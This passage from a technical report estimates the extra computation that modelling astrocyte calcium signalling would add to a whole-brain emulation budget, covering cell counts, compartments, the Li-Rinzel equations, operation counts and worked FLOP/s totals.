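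The fast local responses are the reason to consider 100 updates per second. If such a response takes a tenth of a second to rise, a full cycle lasts a fifth of a second, and capturing it requires at least 10 updates per second. A rate of 100 is ten times that minimum and can time the start of the response to within 10 milliseconds. It could not follow a calcium change lasting only a few milliseconds, but there is no good evidence that behavior depends on astrocyte signals that brief.

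A short delay does not necessarily require a high update rate. If calcium starts rising 120 milliseconds after the neurons fire but takes 10 seconds to peak, a model that updates once per second will reproduce the rise closely, with a small error at the start. It needs a higher rate only if something downstream responds to the first moments of the rise.

In a 2008 study of brain emulation quoted by AI Impacts, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that glial calcium changes over seconds or more and so needs less time resolution than spikes do. That fits the large whole-cell signals well, but the study predates the experiments that found fast responses in astrocyte processes.

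The frequency of transients has a limited effect on the amount of computation, even if a program skips astrocytes whose calcium is at rest. If a typical transient lasts 10 seconds, an astrocyte with 0.5 to 4 of them per minute is active between 8 and 67 percent of the time. Skipping the quiet periods would reduce the number of updates by a factor of 12 at most, and by much less in a busy region. Local transients would need a separate estimate, and *Extracellular Calcium Influx Pathways in Astrocyte Calcium Microdomain Physiology* points out that they vary in duration and also occur when nearby synapses are silent.

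### When a slow signal needs precisely timed inputs

An astrocyte's calcium may change slowly, but the spikes that drive it arrive at precise times. Whether a model has to include those times depends on how the astrocyte responds to the spikes.

The simplest case is an astrocyte that adds up incoming spikes. *Modeling neuron-astrocyte interactions in neural networks using distributed simulation* (Jiang, Aćimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which each spike raises the messenger IP3 by a fixed amount, after which IP3 decays toward its resting level. If the decay has a time constant of 5 seconds, moving a spike by a tenth of a second changes its remaining contribution by only 2 percent. These timing errors also tend to cancel. An astrocyte that monitors 27,000 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, gets thousands of spikes every second, so the model can count them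 between updates.

Counting spikes is not enough if the astrocyte responds to their pattern. Ten spikes within a tenth of a second and ten spread evenly over a second give the same count for that second, but a receptor that detects bursts would respond differently to them. The model then needs a fast running total at the synapse that rises with each spike and fades between spikes. It can wait until a spike arrives to update the total and then pass the result to the slower astrocyte, so the extra computation depends on the number of spikes rather than the astrocyte's update rate.

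Coinciding inputs make the time resolution harder to choose. In the amygdala experiments at RIKEN, astrocytes responded when input from engram neurons and noradrenaline arrived together. Slow updates are good enough if "together" means within a few seconds. If it means within a few milliseconds, the model has to compare arrival times, though here too it could run the comparison only when an input arrives.

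An astrocyte's output can raise the same problem. Slow inward currents may make a group of neurons fire together, an effect Jiang and colleagues reproduced in simulations. The neurons need to receive the current at the same time, but exactly when matters less. A model that starts the current half a second late still starts it simultaneously for the whole group. However, if all the astrocytes in a model share a slow clock, such as one that updates them at the start of each second, unrelated astrocytes that should have acted at different times will falsely appear coordinated. Staggering their update times mostly solves this and takes no extra computation.

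### How many astrocytes there are

A newer counting method gives fewer than 100 billion glial cells in the human brain, and older counts under the microscope range from 40 to 130 billion, so a round figure of 10^11 is toward the high end. For half a century, scientists believed the number was about a trillion, ten for every neuron. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) traces how that error arose and spread.

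Astrocytes make up 20 to 40 percent of glia, according to *Neuron-astrocyte omnidirectional signaling in neurological health and disease*. That gives 2×10^10 to 4×10^10 astrocytes.

*Astrocyte Biocomputing* (O'Neill, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which proposes machine-learning methods inspired by astrocytes, gives a much higher figure of about 50 percent of all brain cells and cites the 2016 review. But the review's figure of roughly half is for all glia combined. If half of the brain's 170 billion or so cells were astrocytes, there would be almost no room for other glia, including oligodendrocytes, which insulate axons.

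Direct counts in human cortex also contradict O'Neill and colleagues. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports averages of 4.8 billion astrocytes in women's neocortex (17 percent of the glia) and 7.8 billion in men's (20 percent). In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) used an electron microscope to map about a cubic millimeter of cortex that surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. They identified 5,474 astrocytes and 20,139 oligodendrocytes. Astrocytes made up 17 percent of the glia and 11 percent of all neurons and glia.

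These counts favor the low end, 2×10^10. The proportion of glia that are astrocytes varies, and Vasile and colleagues mention a study of monkey cortex in which it was 57 percent. Even the 50 percent claim would multiply the estimate by only two to four, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many compartments each astrocyte needs. The estimate could leave out astrocytes in white matter, the tissue made mostly of insulated axons. They have no synapses around them, and Vasile and colleagues think they probably don't influence neurons' signaling.

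### Do human astrocytes really cover two million synapses?

Papers on astrocytes often state that a single human astrocyte covers up to two million synapses. O'Neill and colleagues repeat the figure, and Jiang and colleagues write of "up to millions". If two million were typical, 2×10^10 astrocytes whose territories overlap little would cover 4×10^16 synapses, which is 40 to 400 times as many as the brain has.

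Dividing the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by its 2×10^10 astrocytes gives a more believable estimate of 5,000 to 50,000 synapses per astrocyte. If half of the astrocytes were in white matter, the rest would have 10,000 to 100,000 each. The cubic millimeter of human cortex contained about 150 million synapses, or about 27,000 per astrocyte.

The larger figure comes from scaling up the synapse count for rodents. According to Vasile and colleagues, Oberheim and colleagues started with 20,000 to 120,000 synapses per rodent astrocyte. They found that human astrocytes averaged 142.6 micrometers across, compared with 56 in rodents, which makes the volume 16.5 times as large. Assuming that synapse density is similar in humans and rodents, at 1.1 to 1.4 billion per cubic millimeter, they arrived at 270,000 to 2 million synapses per human astrocyte.

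Two differences explain the gap between 2 million and 27,000. A sphere 142.6 micrometers across has a volume of about 1.5 million cubic micrometers, but the tissue that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped has only about 190,000 cubic micrometers per astrocyte, about an eighth as much. Their tissue also has 8 to 10 times fewer synapses per cubic millimeter. Multiplied, these differences give a factor of about 60 to 80.

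The cell size is the easier of the two to check. A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimeters, which could hold only about 800 million non-overlapping spheres 142.6 micrometers across, even if they filled all of it. The neocortex alone has 5 to 8 billion astrocytes, so cells that large can't be typical unless they overlap far more than anyone has observed. The staining may have favored unusually large cells, and a sphere drawn around an astrocyte's longest branches also includes much space that the cell doesn't fill.

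It is less clear which synapse density is right. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' software missed an estimated 11 percent of excitatory synapses and 35 percent of inhibitory ones, far too few to account for the eightfold difference. But they studied one sample from one patient, and cortex elsewhere may be denser. At the higher density, the same astrocytes would have 200,000 to 270,000 synapses each, still far below 2 million.

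Estimates for rodents are not settled either. *Digital Reconstruction of the Neuro-Glia-Vascular Architecture* describes a computer model with a median of 3,010 synapses per astrocyte, compared with the 100,000 usually cited. The paper attributes the difference to long-distance nerve fibers that the model leaves out.

A model with one compartment per synapse needs 10^14 to 10^15 compartments, however the synapses are divided among astrocytes. The main risk for the computing estimate is calculating the total by multiplying the number of astrocytes by 2 million synapses each, which overestimates it by a factor of 40 to 400.

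### How many compartments each astrocyte needs

Two neighboring parts of an astrocyte need separate compartments only if their calcium levels sometimes differ in a way that changes what neurons receive. If the levels always rise and fall together, one value can represent both.

The table shows four choices. The widths are calculated as if each compartment were a cube. Both the widths and the synapse counts are based on the average territory in Shapson-Coe and colleagues' sample.

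| Compartments per astrocyte | Width of each | Synapses in each | Compartments in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 µm | 27,000 | 2×10^10 to 4×10^10 |
| 100 | 12 µm | 270 | 2×10^12 to 4×10^12 |
| 1,000 | 6 µm | 27 | 2×10^13 to 4×10^13 |
| One per synapse | 2 µm | 1 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

One compartment is enough for signals that fill the whole cell, such as the response to noradrenaline. Jiang and colleagues also use one calcium value per astrocyte, and in their model neurons in the same territory fire together, as they do in experiments. This shows that modeling this effect needs no finer detail, but it doesn't prove that real astrocytes work so simply, because they built slow inward currents into the model.

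Imaging suggests that a single calcium value per astrocyte often misrepresents the rest of the cell, since very little of the calcium activity is in the cell body. *Three-dimensional Ca2+ imaging advances understanding of astrocyte biology* (Bindocci, Savtchouk and colleagues, 2017), from Volterra's group, helped move the field from flat images to whole cells. In the paw experiment, Lines and colleagues found that the active parts of an astrocyte were about 16 micrometers apart on average, so the activity was scattered and did not simply spread outward from one point.

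The same experiment gives a rough count of compartments. Lines and colleagues used squares up to 4.3 micrometers wide, and a rodent astrocyte 56 micrometers across would contain about 130 squares of that width. But their images were two-dimensional, and filling the cell's volume would take about 1,200 cubes of the same width. The choice between 100 and 1,000 compartments therefore depends partly on whether one counts the squares in an image or the cubes in a cell.

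Recordings from hippocampal astrocytes suggest a similar range. When a few spikes activated several synapses together, calcium rose over a region about 12 micrometers wide, which corresponds to 100 compartments per human astrocyte. Spontaneous release at synapses produced responses about 4 micrometers wide, which would take roughly 3,000 compartments per astrocyte to represent.

One compartment per synapse is finer than any of these. At the synapse density in Shapson-Coe and colleagues' sample, a cube 4 micrometers wide contains about 9 synapses, and at the older, higher density it contains 70 to 90. So even the smallest of these responses probably covered several synapses. Panatier and colleagues' experiment is compatible with this because an astrocyte can detect activity at one synapse without keeping a separate record for each. But dyes often miss the astrocyte's thinnest sheets, called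 leaflets, which lie closest to the synapses. Calcium could differ between neighboring leaflets without showing up in these recordings, so a cautious estimate should include one compartment per synapse as an upper limit.

The shape of some human astrocytes also suggests many compartments. Vasile and colleagues describe a type found only in humans and other higher primates, with one to five fibers, each up to a millimeter long. The fibers have swellings about every 10 micrometers, which researchers have proposed divide them into separate compartments. A cell with five full-length fibers would then have about 500 compartments. These astrocytes are sparse, so they would barely change the total for the brain.

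### What networks of astrocytes add

Gap junctions join astrocytes into networks, so a model may have to calculate how much IP3 or calcium passes between them. This adds some arithmetic at the borders between cells but no new compartments. Hirase, Qian and colleagues (2004), in *Calcium Dynamics of Cortical Astrocytic Networks In Vivo*, imaged astrocytes in the cortex of anesthetized rats and found that neighboring cells tended to be active at around the same time, especially when nearby neurons fired more. If coupling makes neighbors similar enough, one value could represent a whole group of astrocytes, and the model would need fewer compartments.

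Astrocyte networks can be very large. *Large networks of support cells in the brain* (Viciano, 2026) describes a study by Cooper and colleagues in which astrocytes in chosen parts of a mouse's brain made an enzyme that labeled molecules passing through their gap junctions. The labeled molecules reached the opposite hemisphere, and some networks linked regions whose neurons had no connections with each other. A few weeks after the researchers trimmed the whiskers on one side of the face, the network in the corresponding brain area was smaller and differently organized.

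The mice received the marker in their drinking water for a week, which gave it plenty of time to travel, so these results don't establish that astrocytes send rapid messages across the brain. Aiman Saab, a co-author, suggests that the networks may distribute protective molecules or metabolic by-products when a region's energy supply fails. A model would need memory to store which astrocytes are connected, but if the connections change over weeks, it would rarely have to update them.

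The minutes-long responses that Cahill and colleagues saw in neighboring astrocytes are better evidence of signaling between cells. A model doesn't need to update such long responses often, but because of them it can't treat each astrocyte as isolated.

### Combining the two choices

The fastest astrocyte signals are also the most local, while signals that fill whole cells or networks take seconds or minutes. A model can therefore use different update rates at different scales. For example, it could update one value for the whole astrocyte once per second and 1,000 local values 100 times per second. The local values would then account for nearly all of the computation, at 100,000 updates per second in each astrocyte, and would be needed only if the fast local signals matter.

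A reasonable middle choice is 100 compartments updated 10 times per second. This covers the whole-cell transients, the waves and the regional responses about 12 micrometers wide, but it would blur the smallest and fastest events. If the brain's performance depends on those events too, a model may need 1,000 compartments, or one per synapse, updated 100 times per second.

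## Choosing the equations and counting their operations

The number of operations needed to update the calcium value in a compartment depends on how closely the model's equations follow the chemistry. A simple running sum of recent activity takes about 2 to 5 operations per update, and the Li-Rinzel model, a standard set of equations for calcium release from a cell's internal stores, takes about 50. Simulations that treat each chemical reaction as a random event take far more.

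### A running sum

The simplest astrocyte model is a running sum, like the one that might be enough for the signal that makes zebrafish give up swimming. It takes two operations per update:

New sum = decay factor × old sum + recent activity

Converting the sum into a factor that strengthens or weakens synapses takes about two more operations, and checking whether it has crossed a threshold takes another.

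*Influence of astrocyte feedback and noise on breathing neural clusters* (Nguessap, Njougouo and Ferreira, 2026) uses an equation of this kind to set one shared strength for all the synapses among ten simulated neurons. The equation makes the strength decay steadily, replenishes it at a constant rate, and raises it after a delay when the neurons fire in step. Three neurons with identical inputs drifted in and out of synchrony at every delay tested, up to nearly a third of the length of the simulation, so the exact timing of the astrocyte's response hardly mattered. This is encouraging for simple models, though ten neurons are a very small test. The equation needs only about four operations per update, but the model must also measure how synchronized the neurons are, which takes more arithmetic than the equation.

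Menesse, Millán and Torres (2025), in *Astrocyte-Mediated Higher-Order Control of Synaptic Plasticity*, added a calcium threshold. In their model, spikes raise IP3, IP3 raises calcium, and both decay. While calcium is above the threshold, the astrocyte changes the probability that its synapses release transmitter. They tested the model on a ring of three excitatory neurons, where activity tended to circulate endlessly and drown out outside input. An astrocyte that weakened the synapses helped prevent this, and it worked better when it covered several synapses. But when it covered all three, rapid stimulation could silence the output neuron.

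A running sum can't amplify a small rise in its input into a large one, or oscillate when that input is steady. If neighboring astrocytes share their sums, a rise fades with distance instead of traveling as a wave. A modeler can imitate some of these effects with extra rules, such as a jump in calcium once enough of the cell is active.

### The Li-Rinzel equations

The Li-Rinzel model produces oscillations and amplification from the calcium chemistry itself. Li and Rinzel published it in 1994 as a simplification of an earlier model by De Young and Keizer. In 2003 Nadkarni and Jung added an input from synapses and an output to neurons. The version in NEST's *astrocyte_lr_1994*, part of an open-source program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, combines all of this work. It tracks three quantities:

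- C, the calcium concentration in the cell fluid outside the internal store
- P, the IP3 concentration
- h, the fraction of IP3 channels that calcium has not yet shut down

Calcium changes through three flows between the store and the surrounding fluid:

dC/dt = channel − pump + leak

channel = r × V₁ × (m × n × h)³ × (E − C)

pump = V₂ × C² ÷ (K₁² + C²)

leak = r × V₃ × (E − C)

Here dC/dt is the rate at which C changes, E is the calcium concentration in the store, and r is the store's volume divided by the volume of the surrounding fluid. V₁ sets the maximum speed of the channels, V₂ the maximum speed of the pump, and V₃ the rate of the leak. Calcium flows out through the channels and the leak in proportion to the difference in concentration, E − C. The pump returns calcium to the store and runs at half its maximum speed when C equals K₁.

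The flow through the channels also depends on how many are open:

m = P ÷ (P + K₂)

n = C ÷ (C + K₃)

E = (T − C) ÷ r

Here m is the fraction of IP3 binding sites that are occupied, and n is the fraction of occupied sites among those where calcium helps to open the channel. K₂ and K₃ are the concentrations at which half the sites are occupied. The product m × n × h is cubed because, in the model, a channel can open only when three identical parts of it are all in the right state. T is the total calcium in the cell, expressed as the concentration it would have if all of it were in the fluid outside the store. T is fixed, so E can be calculated from C.

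The shutdown of the channels has its own equation:

dh/dt = a × (1 − h) − b × h

a = k × K₄ × (P + K₂) ÷ (P + K₅)

b = k × C

Channels recover at rate a and shut down at rate b, which increases with calcium. K₄ and K₅ describe how tightly calcium and IP3 bind to the channel as it shuts down, and k sets the overall speed. A rise in calcium immediately increases n, which opens more channels, but h falls only gradually. With NEST's default values, h takes about 14 seconds to adjust when the cell is at rest and about 4 seconds when calcium reaches 1 micromolar. This delay lets a burst of calcium release build up before it stops.

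The last equation describes the input from synapses:

dP/dt = (P₀ − P) ÷ τ + spike input

By default, the decay time τ is about 7 seconds, and each spike adds 0.0002 micromolar of IP3 for a connection of standard strength. A steady 100 spikes per second would nearly double IP3 from its resting level P₀ of 0.16 micromolar. An astrocyte with 27,000 synapses would receive many more spikes, so a modeler would have to lower the amount per spike.

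The output is a slow inward current in nearby neurons. It is zero until calcium passes a threshold, then grows with the logarithm of the excess:

current = scale × ln((C − threshold) ÷ 1 nanomolar)

An excess of 100 nanomolar produces only twice as much current as an excess of 10. Nadkarni and Jung fitted this curve to experimental data. The curve does not describe how glutamate leaves the astrocyte, and it can't represent astrocytes whose calcium rises without releasing glutamate.

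### What the Li-Rinzel model reproduces

To match calcium recordings, Jiang and colleagues tried 100,000 combinations of five parameters and kept those that gave realistic transients. The resulting astrocytes had about 0.5 to 1.5 transients per minute, each lasting 1 to 5 seconds. The frequency fits the experiments well, but the durations cover only the short end of the measured range of 1 to 20 seconds. Jiang and colleagues also note that any model with the same spontaneous calcium activity could give the same results for synchronization between neurons, so a simpler set of equations might work as well for studying synchronization.

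The model holds total calcium constant, so it leaves out calcium that enters through the outer membrane, which accounts for much of the activity near synapses. It also omits the feedback in which calcium stimulates IP3 production. *Glutamate regulation of calcium and IP3 oscillating and pulsating dynamics in astrocytes* (2009) adds this feedback in its ChI model and glutamate-driven IP3 production in its G-ChI model. The extra terms might take 20 to 40 operations per update.

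*Nonlinear gap junctions enable long-distance propagation of pulsating calcium waves* (2010) reports that the ChI model reproduces most of the available data on calcium oscillations in single astrocytes. When gap junctions link many of these cells, pulsing waves can travel long distances, provided the flow of IP3 between neighbors is not proportional to the difference in their IP3 concentrations.

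### Counting the operations

NEST also provides a short program that calculates the rates of change in these equations. In the table, each addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison counts as one operation. Cubing a number takes two multiplications, so it counts as two. The logarithm counts as one, although a computer may need 10 or 20 basic operations to evaluate it.

| Calculation | Operations |
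|---|---|
| Keep calcium within its allowed range | 4 |
| Recovery rate, a | 5 |
| Shutdown rate, b | 1 |
| Calcium in the store, E | 2 |
| IP3 binding, m | 2 |
| Calcium binding, n | 2 |
| Flow through the channels | 8 |
| Flow through the pump | 6 |
| Leak | 3 |
| Rate of change of calcium | 2 |
| Rate of change of IP3, without spikes | 2 |
| Rate of change of h | 4 |
| **All rates of change** | **41** |
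| Advance C, P and h by one step | 6 |
| Slow inward current | 5 |
| **Total** | **52** |

A programmer could reduce the total to about 43 by calculating the constants in advance and reusing shared terms. But Jiang and colleagues add random fluctuations to calcium, and generating each random number might take another 10 or 20 operations. About 50 operations is a reasonable round estimate for one isolated compartment.

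Linked compartments need more operations. If the model divides an astrocyte into small cubes, each cube shares its six faces with neighbors, so there are about three borders per cube. At each border, the model subtracts one concentration from the other, multiplies the difference by a diffusion rate, and adjusts both cubes, which takes four operations. That adds about 12 operations per compartment for each substance that moves, or about 24 for calcium and IP3 together.

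### The method of solving the equations

The total of 52 is based on Euler's method, the simplest way of advancing the equations. The program multiplies each rate of change by the length of the time step and adds the result to the old value. This works only if the rates change little during the step.

With NEST's default values, one update per second is too slow for Euler's method. When calcium is slightly above its resting level, the excess initially shrinks at a rate of about 3.6 times its size per second. A one-second step would subtract 3.6 times the excess, leaving calcium below its resting level by 2.6 times the original excess, and further steps would increase the error. At 10 updates per second, each step removes 36 percent of the excess, compared with about 30 percent in the exact solution, which is tolerable for a rough model. At 100 updates per second, Euler's method and the exact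 solution almost agree.

A modeler who wants calcium values only once per second would therefore have to take several smaller steps between values or use a more stable method. The running sum avoids this problem because its exact decay factor is easy to calculate for any step length.

Jiang and colleagues used the more accurate Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which calculates all the rates of change at six points within each step. At 41 operations per point, this takes 246 operations. Combining the results and estimating the error takes about 50 more for each of the three variables, so the whole step takes roughly 400. The method can adjust the length of its steps, but in these simulations no step could exceed 0.2 milliseconds, the coarsest time grid used for the network. The method therefore took at least 5,000 steps per second, far more than are needed to simulate slow calcium signals.

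### Realistic shapes and single channels

More detailed models help biologists study what they can't measure directly. Savtchenko, Bard and colleagues built a program called ASTRO that reconstructs the shape of an astrocyte (*Disentangling astroglial physiology with a realistic cell model in silico*, 2018). They traced the main branches of rat astrocytes under a microscope, then added thin processes at random to match measurements from electron microscopy. The resulting model cells had 35,000 to 45,000 compartments.

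The team used ASTRO to estimate how strongly proteins in an astrocyte bind calcium. In anesthetized mice, calcium waves within single astrocytes traveled at 3.9 micrometers per second. The team adjusted the binding in the model until its waves moved at that speed, which narrowed the possible combinations of protein concentration and binding strength.

Savtchenko and colleagues describe full calcium simulations as "highly resource-consuming" and routinely ran them on a cluster of 12 computers, but they give no operation count. Their model divides each cylindrical compartment into a core and four surrounding shells, so one astrocyte has about 200,000 calcium values. Even at 50 operations per value, updating the whole cell once would take about 10 million operations.

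It is unclear how much of this detail matters. Savtchenko and colleagues found only subtle differences in calcium waves between two cells with different main branches, but both cells had thin processes with the same statistical properties. In *Modeling reaction–diffusion processes in simplified to complex astroglial branchlet geometries*, Keto, Seppälä and colleagues (2026) compared thin processes using shapes from electron microscopy. Processes from human astrocytes and from mouse Bergmann glia, a related cell type in the cerebellum, produced distinct calcium signals. The exact layout of the main branches may therefore matter less than the shape of the thin processes. A simpler model could represent some of the effect of this shape by giving its compartments different constants, which takes more memory but no extra operations.

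The finest astrocyte processes are so small that it is doubtful whether calcium concentration is a meaningful quantity in them. *Simulation of calcium signaling in fine astrocytic processes* models a cylinder 1 micrometer long and 0.1 micrometers in radius. At a typical resting concentration of 70 nanomolar, that volume contains an average of only one or two free calcium ions. One channel opening can change the concentration enormously, so the model treats each chemical reaction as a random event. Random numbers determine which reaction happens next and when, and they must be drawn repeatedly, so the computation grows with the number of reactions.

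Covelo, Badoual and Denizot (2022) write in *Reinforcing Interdisciplinary Collaborations to Unravel the Astrocyte “Calcium Code”* that simulations of astrocyte calcium often take a lot of time and computing power. Simulating a whole cell instead of one short process would take vastly more computation. The hippocampal astrocytes that Savtchenko and colleagues modeled had volumes of 3,000 to 4,800 cubic micrometers, equal to roughly 100,000 to 150,000 such cylindrical processes. Covelo and colleagues say these models are useful for predicting signals too small or fast for microscopes to detect, and for generating artificial images to test the software that analyzes real ones.

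Random events don't always require a random simulation. Keto and colleagues compared four programs on equivalent calcium problems. One follows every particle, two divide the space into small volumes and count the molecules in each, and one treats concentrations as continuous. Their results were broadly consistent. But the comparison covered diffusion and binding to the protein calmodulin, not release from IP3 channels, where one random opening can trigger many others. If such openings affect neurons mainly by starting calcium transients at unpredictable times, adding a random term to the Li-Rinzel equations may be enough. No behavioral experiment has yet shown that a more detailed model is needed.

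### Sensing spikes and acting on synapses

Besides solving the calcium equations, the model has to update the astrocyte's input after each spike and apply the astrocyte's effect to the synapses. These steps are easy to forget because each takes only about one operation, but an astrocyte may have tens of thousands of synapses.

The Li-Rinzel model adds a fixed amount to IP3 for each spike, which takes one operation. Menesse and colleagues model this step more realistically, with a separate IP3 value for each synapse that rises less per spike as it approaches a maximum. This takes about five operations per spike, plus the calculation of how far the value has decayed since the previous spike. If the astrocyte responds only to average activity, a model can use the firing rates of groups of neurons instead, which can take fewer than one operation per spike.

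The most direct way to model an astrocyte's effect on a synapse is to multiply the synapse's strength by the astrocyte's current factor whenever a spike arrives, which also takes one operation per spike. Alternatively, the model can store an adjusted strength for every synapse and recalculate it once per second. The number of operations then depends on the number of synapses instead of the number of spikes.

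Recalculating every synapse's strength once per second takes 1 to 10 times as many operations as applying the factor to each spike, because synapses in the baseline budget receive only 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average. Recalculating would save computation only if synapses received more than one spike per second, as older estimates assumed, or if the model recalculated strengths less often. It also requires storing both the original and the adjusted strength of each synapse.

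These figures are for one astrocyte with 27,000 synapses, the average in the sample of human cortex:

| Task | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Sense each spike | 2,700 to 27,000 |
| Apply the astrocyte's factor to each spike | 2,700 to 27,000 |
| Or recalculate every synaptic strength once per second | 27,000 |
| Update a running sum 10 times per second | 20 to 50 |
| Update one Li-Rinzel compartment 10 times per second | 500 |
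| Update 100 isolated Li-Rinzel compartments 10 times per second | 50,000 |

With one compartment, communicating with the synapses takes many times more computation than calculating calcium. With 100 compartments, the two take roughly comparable amounts when spikes are frequent, and calculating calcium takes most of the computation when spikes are rare.

Some astrocyte effects don't require any operations at individual synapses. For a slow inward current, the model multiplies the current by a connection strength and adds the result to the neuron's total input, which takes two operations per affected neuron each time the astrocyte updates. The model also needs one extra addition each time it calculates the neuron's voltage. In Izhikevich's neuron model, that would add one operation to the existing count of about 13 per millisecond.

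## Working out the extra operations per second

Astrocytes add two kinds of work to a brain model. The model has to keep recalculating the calcium inside them, and it has to pass information between astrocytes and synapses when spikes arrive:

Extra FLOP/s = (astrocytes × compartments per astrocyte × updates per second × operations per update) + (spikes through synapses per second × operations for sensing and acting)

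The first term depends on an update rate that the modeler chooses, which stays the same whether or not the cell is active. The second depends on how often neurons fire. The totals below are this report's own calculations from estimates of each input, not published figures, and they are no more reliable than those estimates.

### Worked cases

Suppose the brain has 2×10^10 astrocytes, and the model gives each one a single calcium value. It updates that value 10 times per second with the Li-Rinzel equations, at about 50 operations per update:

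2×10^10 × 1 × 10 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

Dividing each astrocyte into 100 compartments raises the estimate to 10^15 operations per second. Using one compartment per synapse gives 10^14 to 10^15 compartments, regardless of the number of astrocytes. That would require 5×10^16 to 5×10^17 operations per second.

The second term requires about two operations per spike, one for sensing and one for acting. If every synapse receives one spike per second, that adds 2×10^14 to 2×10^15 FLOP/s. At the baseline's lowest rate, one spike every 10 seconds, the low end falls to 2×10^13 FLOP/s.

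The table compares each case with the bottom of the baseline budget, the best guess and the top.

| Case | Extra FLOP/s | Relative to 10^13 | Relative to 10^15 | Relative to 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running sum per astrocyte, 10 updates per second | 4×10^11 to 10^12 | 4 to 10% | 0.04 to 0.1% | 0.001% or less |
| One Li-Rinzel compartment per astrocyte, 10 updates per second | 10^13 | Equal | 1% | 0.01% |
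| Sensing and acting on every spike | 2×10^13 to 2×10^15 | 2 to 200 times | 2 to 200% | 0.02 to 2% |
| 100 compartments, 10 updates per second | 10^15 | 100 times | Equal | 1% |
| One compartment on a neuron model's 0.1-millisecond step | 10^16 | 1,000 times | 10 times | 10% |
| 1,000 compartments, 100 updates per second | 10^17 | 10,000 times | 100 times | Equal |
| One compartment per synapse, 10 updates per second | 5×10^16 to 5×10^17 | 5,000 to 50,000 times | 50 to 500 times | 50 to 500% |

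Depending on the assumptions, astrocytes could add 1 percent to the best guess or multiply it several hundred times. The middle case, with 100 compartments, roughly doubles it. Including sensing and acting would bring that case to between 1×10^15 and 3×10^15 operations per second, and including the flow of calcium and IP3 between neighboring compartments would increase the calcium term by about half.

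Some of the most extreme comparisons in the table can't occur, because the baseline reaches 10^13 only if the brain has 10^14 synapses, while the figure of 5×10^17 for astrocytes assumes 10^15. Comparing the two at a single synapse avoids this mismatch. A compartment there takes 500 FLOP/s, and transmission at the synapse takes between 0.1 and 100 FLOP/s. One compartment per synapse therefore takes 5 to 5,000 times as much computation as transmission, however many synapses there are. Sensing and acting take 0.02 to 2 times as much computation as transmission, because both scale with the same spikes.

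### Why slow cells can still take a lot of computation

An astrocyte signal can be slow to trigger, to reach its target and to have an effect, and still occupy thousands of compartments that each need their own calculations. When Carlsmith argues that slow signals should need less computation, he judges speed mainly by those three delays.

A neuron in Izhikevich's model gets 1,000 updates per second. An astrocyte with one compartment gets only 10, but one with 100 compartments also gets 1,000. Each astrocyte update takes about 50 operations, compared with 13 for a neuron. There are about five times as many neurons as astrocytes, so with 100 compartments per astrocyte, the two cell types need nearly the same amount of computation, about 10^15 FLOP/s each.

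The baseline budget counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens between once a second and once every 10 seconds. The model updates the astrocyte compartment beside that synapse 10 times per second, or 10 to 100 times per spike, even though astrocyte calcium signals are slower than synaptic ones.

The slowness of calcium signals therefore keeps the computation small only if the astrocyte has few compartments or the model can skip the inactive ones. If only 1 percent of compartments are active at any moment, skipping the rest would cut the calcium calculations for one compartment per synapse from 5×10^16–5×10^17 to 5×10^14–5×10^15 operations per second.

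But the program has to determine which compartments to skip. If it checks every compartment 10 times per second, at one operation per check, the checks alone take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, twice as much as the remaining calcium calculations. A better program would update a compartment only when a spike or a change in a neighboring compartment triggers the update.

It is also doubtful that 99 percent of compartments are quiet. In the paw experiment by Lines and colleagues, nearly a fifth of an astrocyte's imaged squares were active on average even when its cell body did not respond. Skipping the inactive squares would cut the computation for such a cell about fivefold. The reduction could be larger in an undisturbed animal, or smaller if compartments need updates while they recover.

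Time steps are much easier to skip with a running sum, because its decay follows a known curve. When a spike arrives, the program can work out how far the sum has fallen since the last one, then add the new input. If each update takes 10 operations for the exponential and 5 for the rest, one running sum per synapse would take 1.5×10^14 to 1.5×10^16 FLOP/s. That would give every synapse its own slow astrocyte signal with far less computation than the Li-Rinzel version, though the signal could not amplify itself or oscillate.

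### Which input matters most

The table starts from the case with 100 compartments, chosen for convenience, and changes one input at a time. It covers only the calcium calculations, which require 10^15 FLOP/s in the starting case.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Resulting FLOP/s | Highest result ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartments per astrocyte | 100 | 1 to 50,000 | 10^13 to 5×10^17 | 50,000 |
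| Operations per update | 50 | 2 to 400 | 4×10^13 to 8×10^15 | 200 |
| Updates per second | 10 | 1 to 100 | 10^14 to 10^16 | 100 |
| Astrocytes | 2×10^10 | 10^10 to 4×10^10 | 5×10^14 to 2×10^15 | 4 |

The number of compartments affects the estimate far more than any other input. An experiment showing that neurons need only one calcium value per astrocyte would cut the middle estimate by a factor of 100. A perfect count of the brain's astrocytes would probably change it by no more than a factor of two.

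The number of astrocytes is already fairly well constrained. The low end of the range excludes astrocytes in white matter, which are assumed to make up half of the total. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* cites counts in which astrocytes never exceeded 20 percent of all cells in any region of the mouse brain. As a rough check, applying that limit to the human brain's total of about 170 billion cells gives at most 3.4×10^10 astrocytes. The agreement is reassuring, although humans have a different mix of cells from mice.

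The estimates of operations per update range from a simple running sum to the elaborate solver that Jiang and colleagues used. Much of this range reflects the programmer's choice of method, so the biology may not require nearly as many operations as the highest estimate.

Even a detailed model may also need fewer than one compartment per synapse, because some synapses have no astrocyte touching them. Kikuchi, Gonzalez-Soriano and colleagues filled astrocytes in the rat's touch-sensing cortex with a marker and examined the surrounding synapses in three dimensions with an electron microscope. They found that 68 percent touched an astrocyte process. Leaving out the other 32 percent would reduce the estimate for one compartment per synapse to between 3.4×10^16 and 3.4×10^17, and would cut the figures for sensing and acting by the same proportion. Some of the omitted synapses might still matter,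 though, because glutamate can spill out of a synapse and reach an astrocyte that doesn't touch it. The reduction is much smaller than the uncertainty about whether synapses need separate compartments at all.

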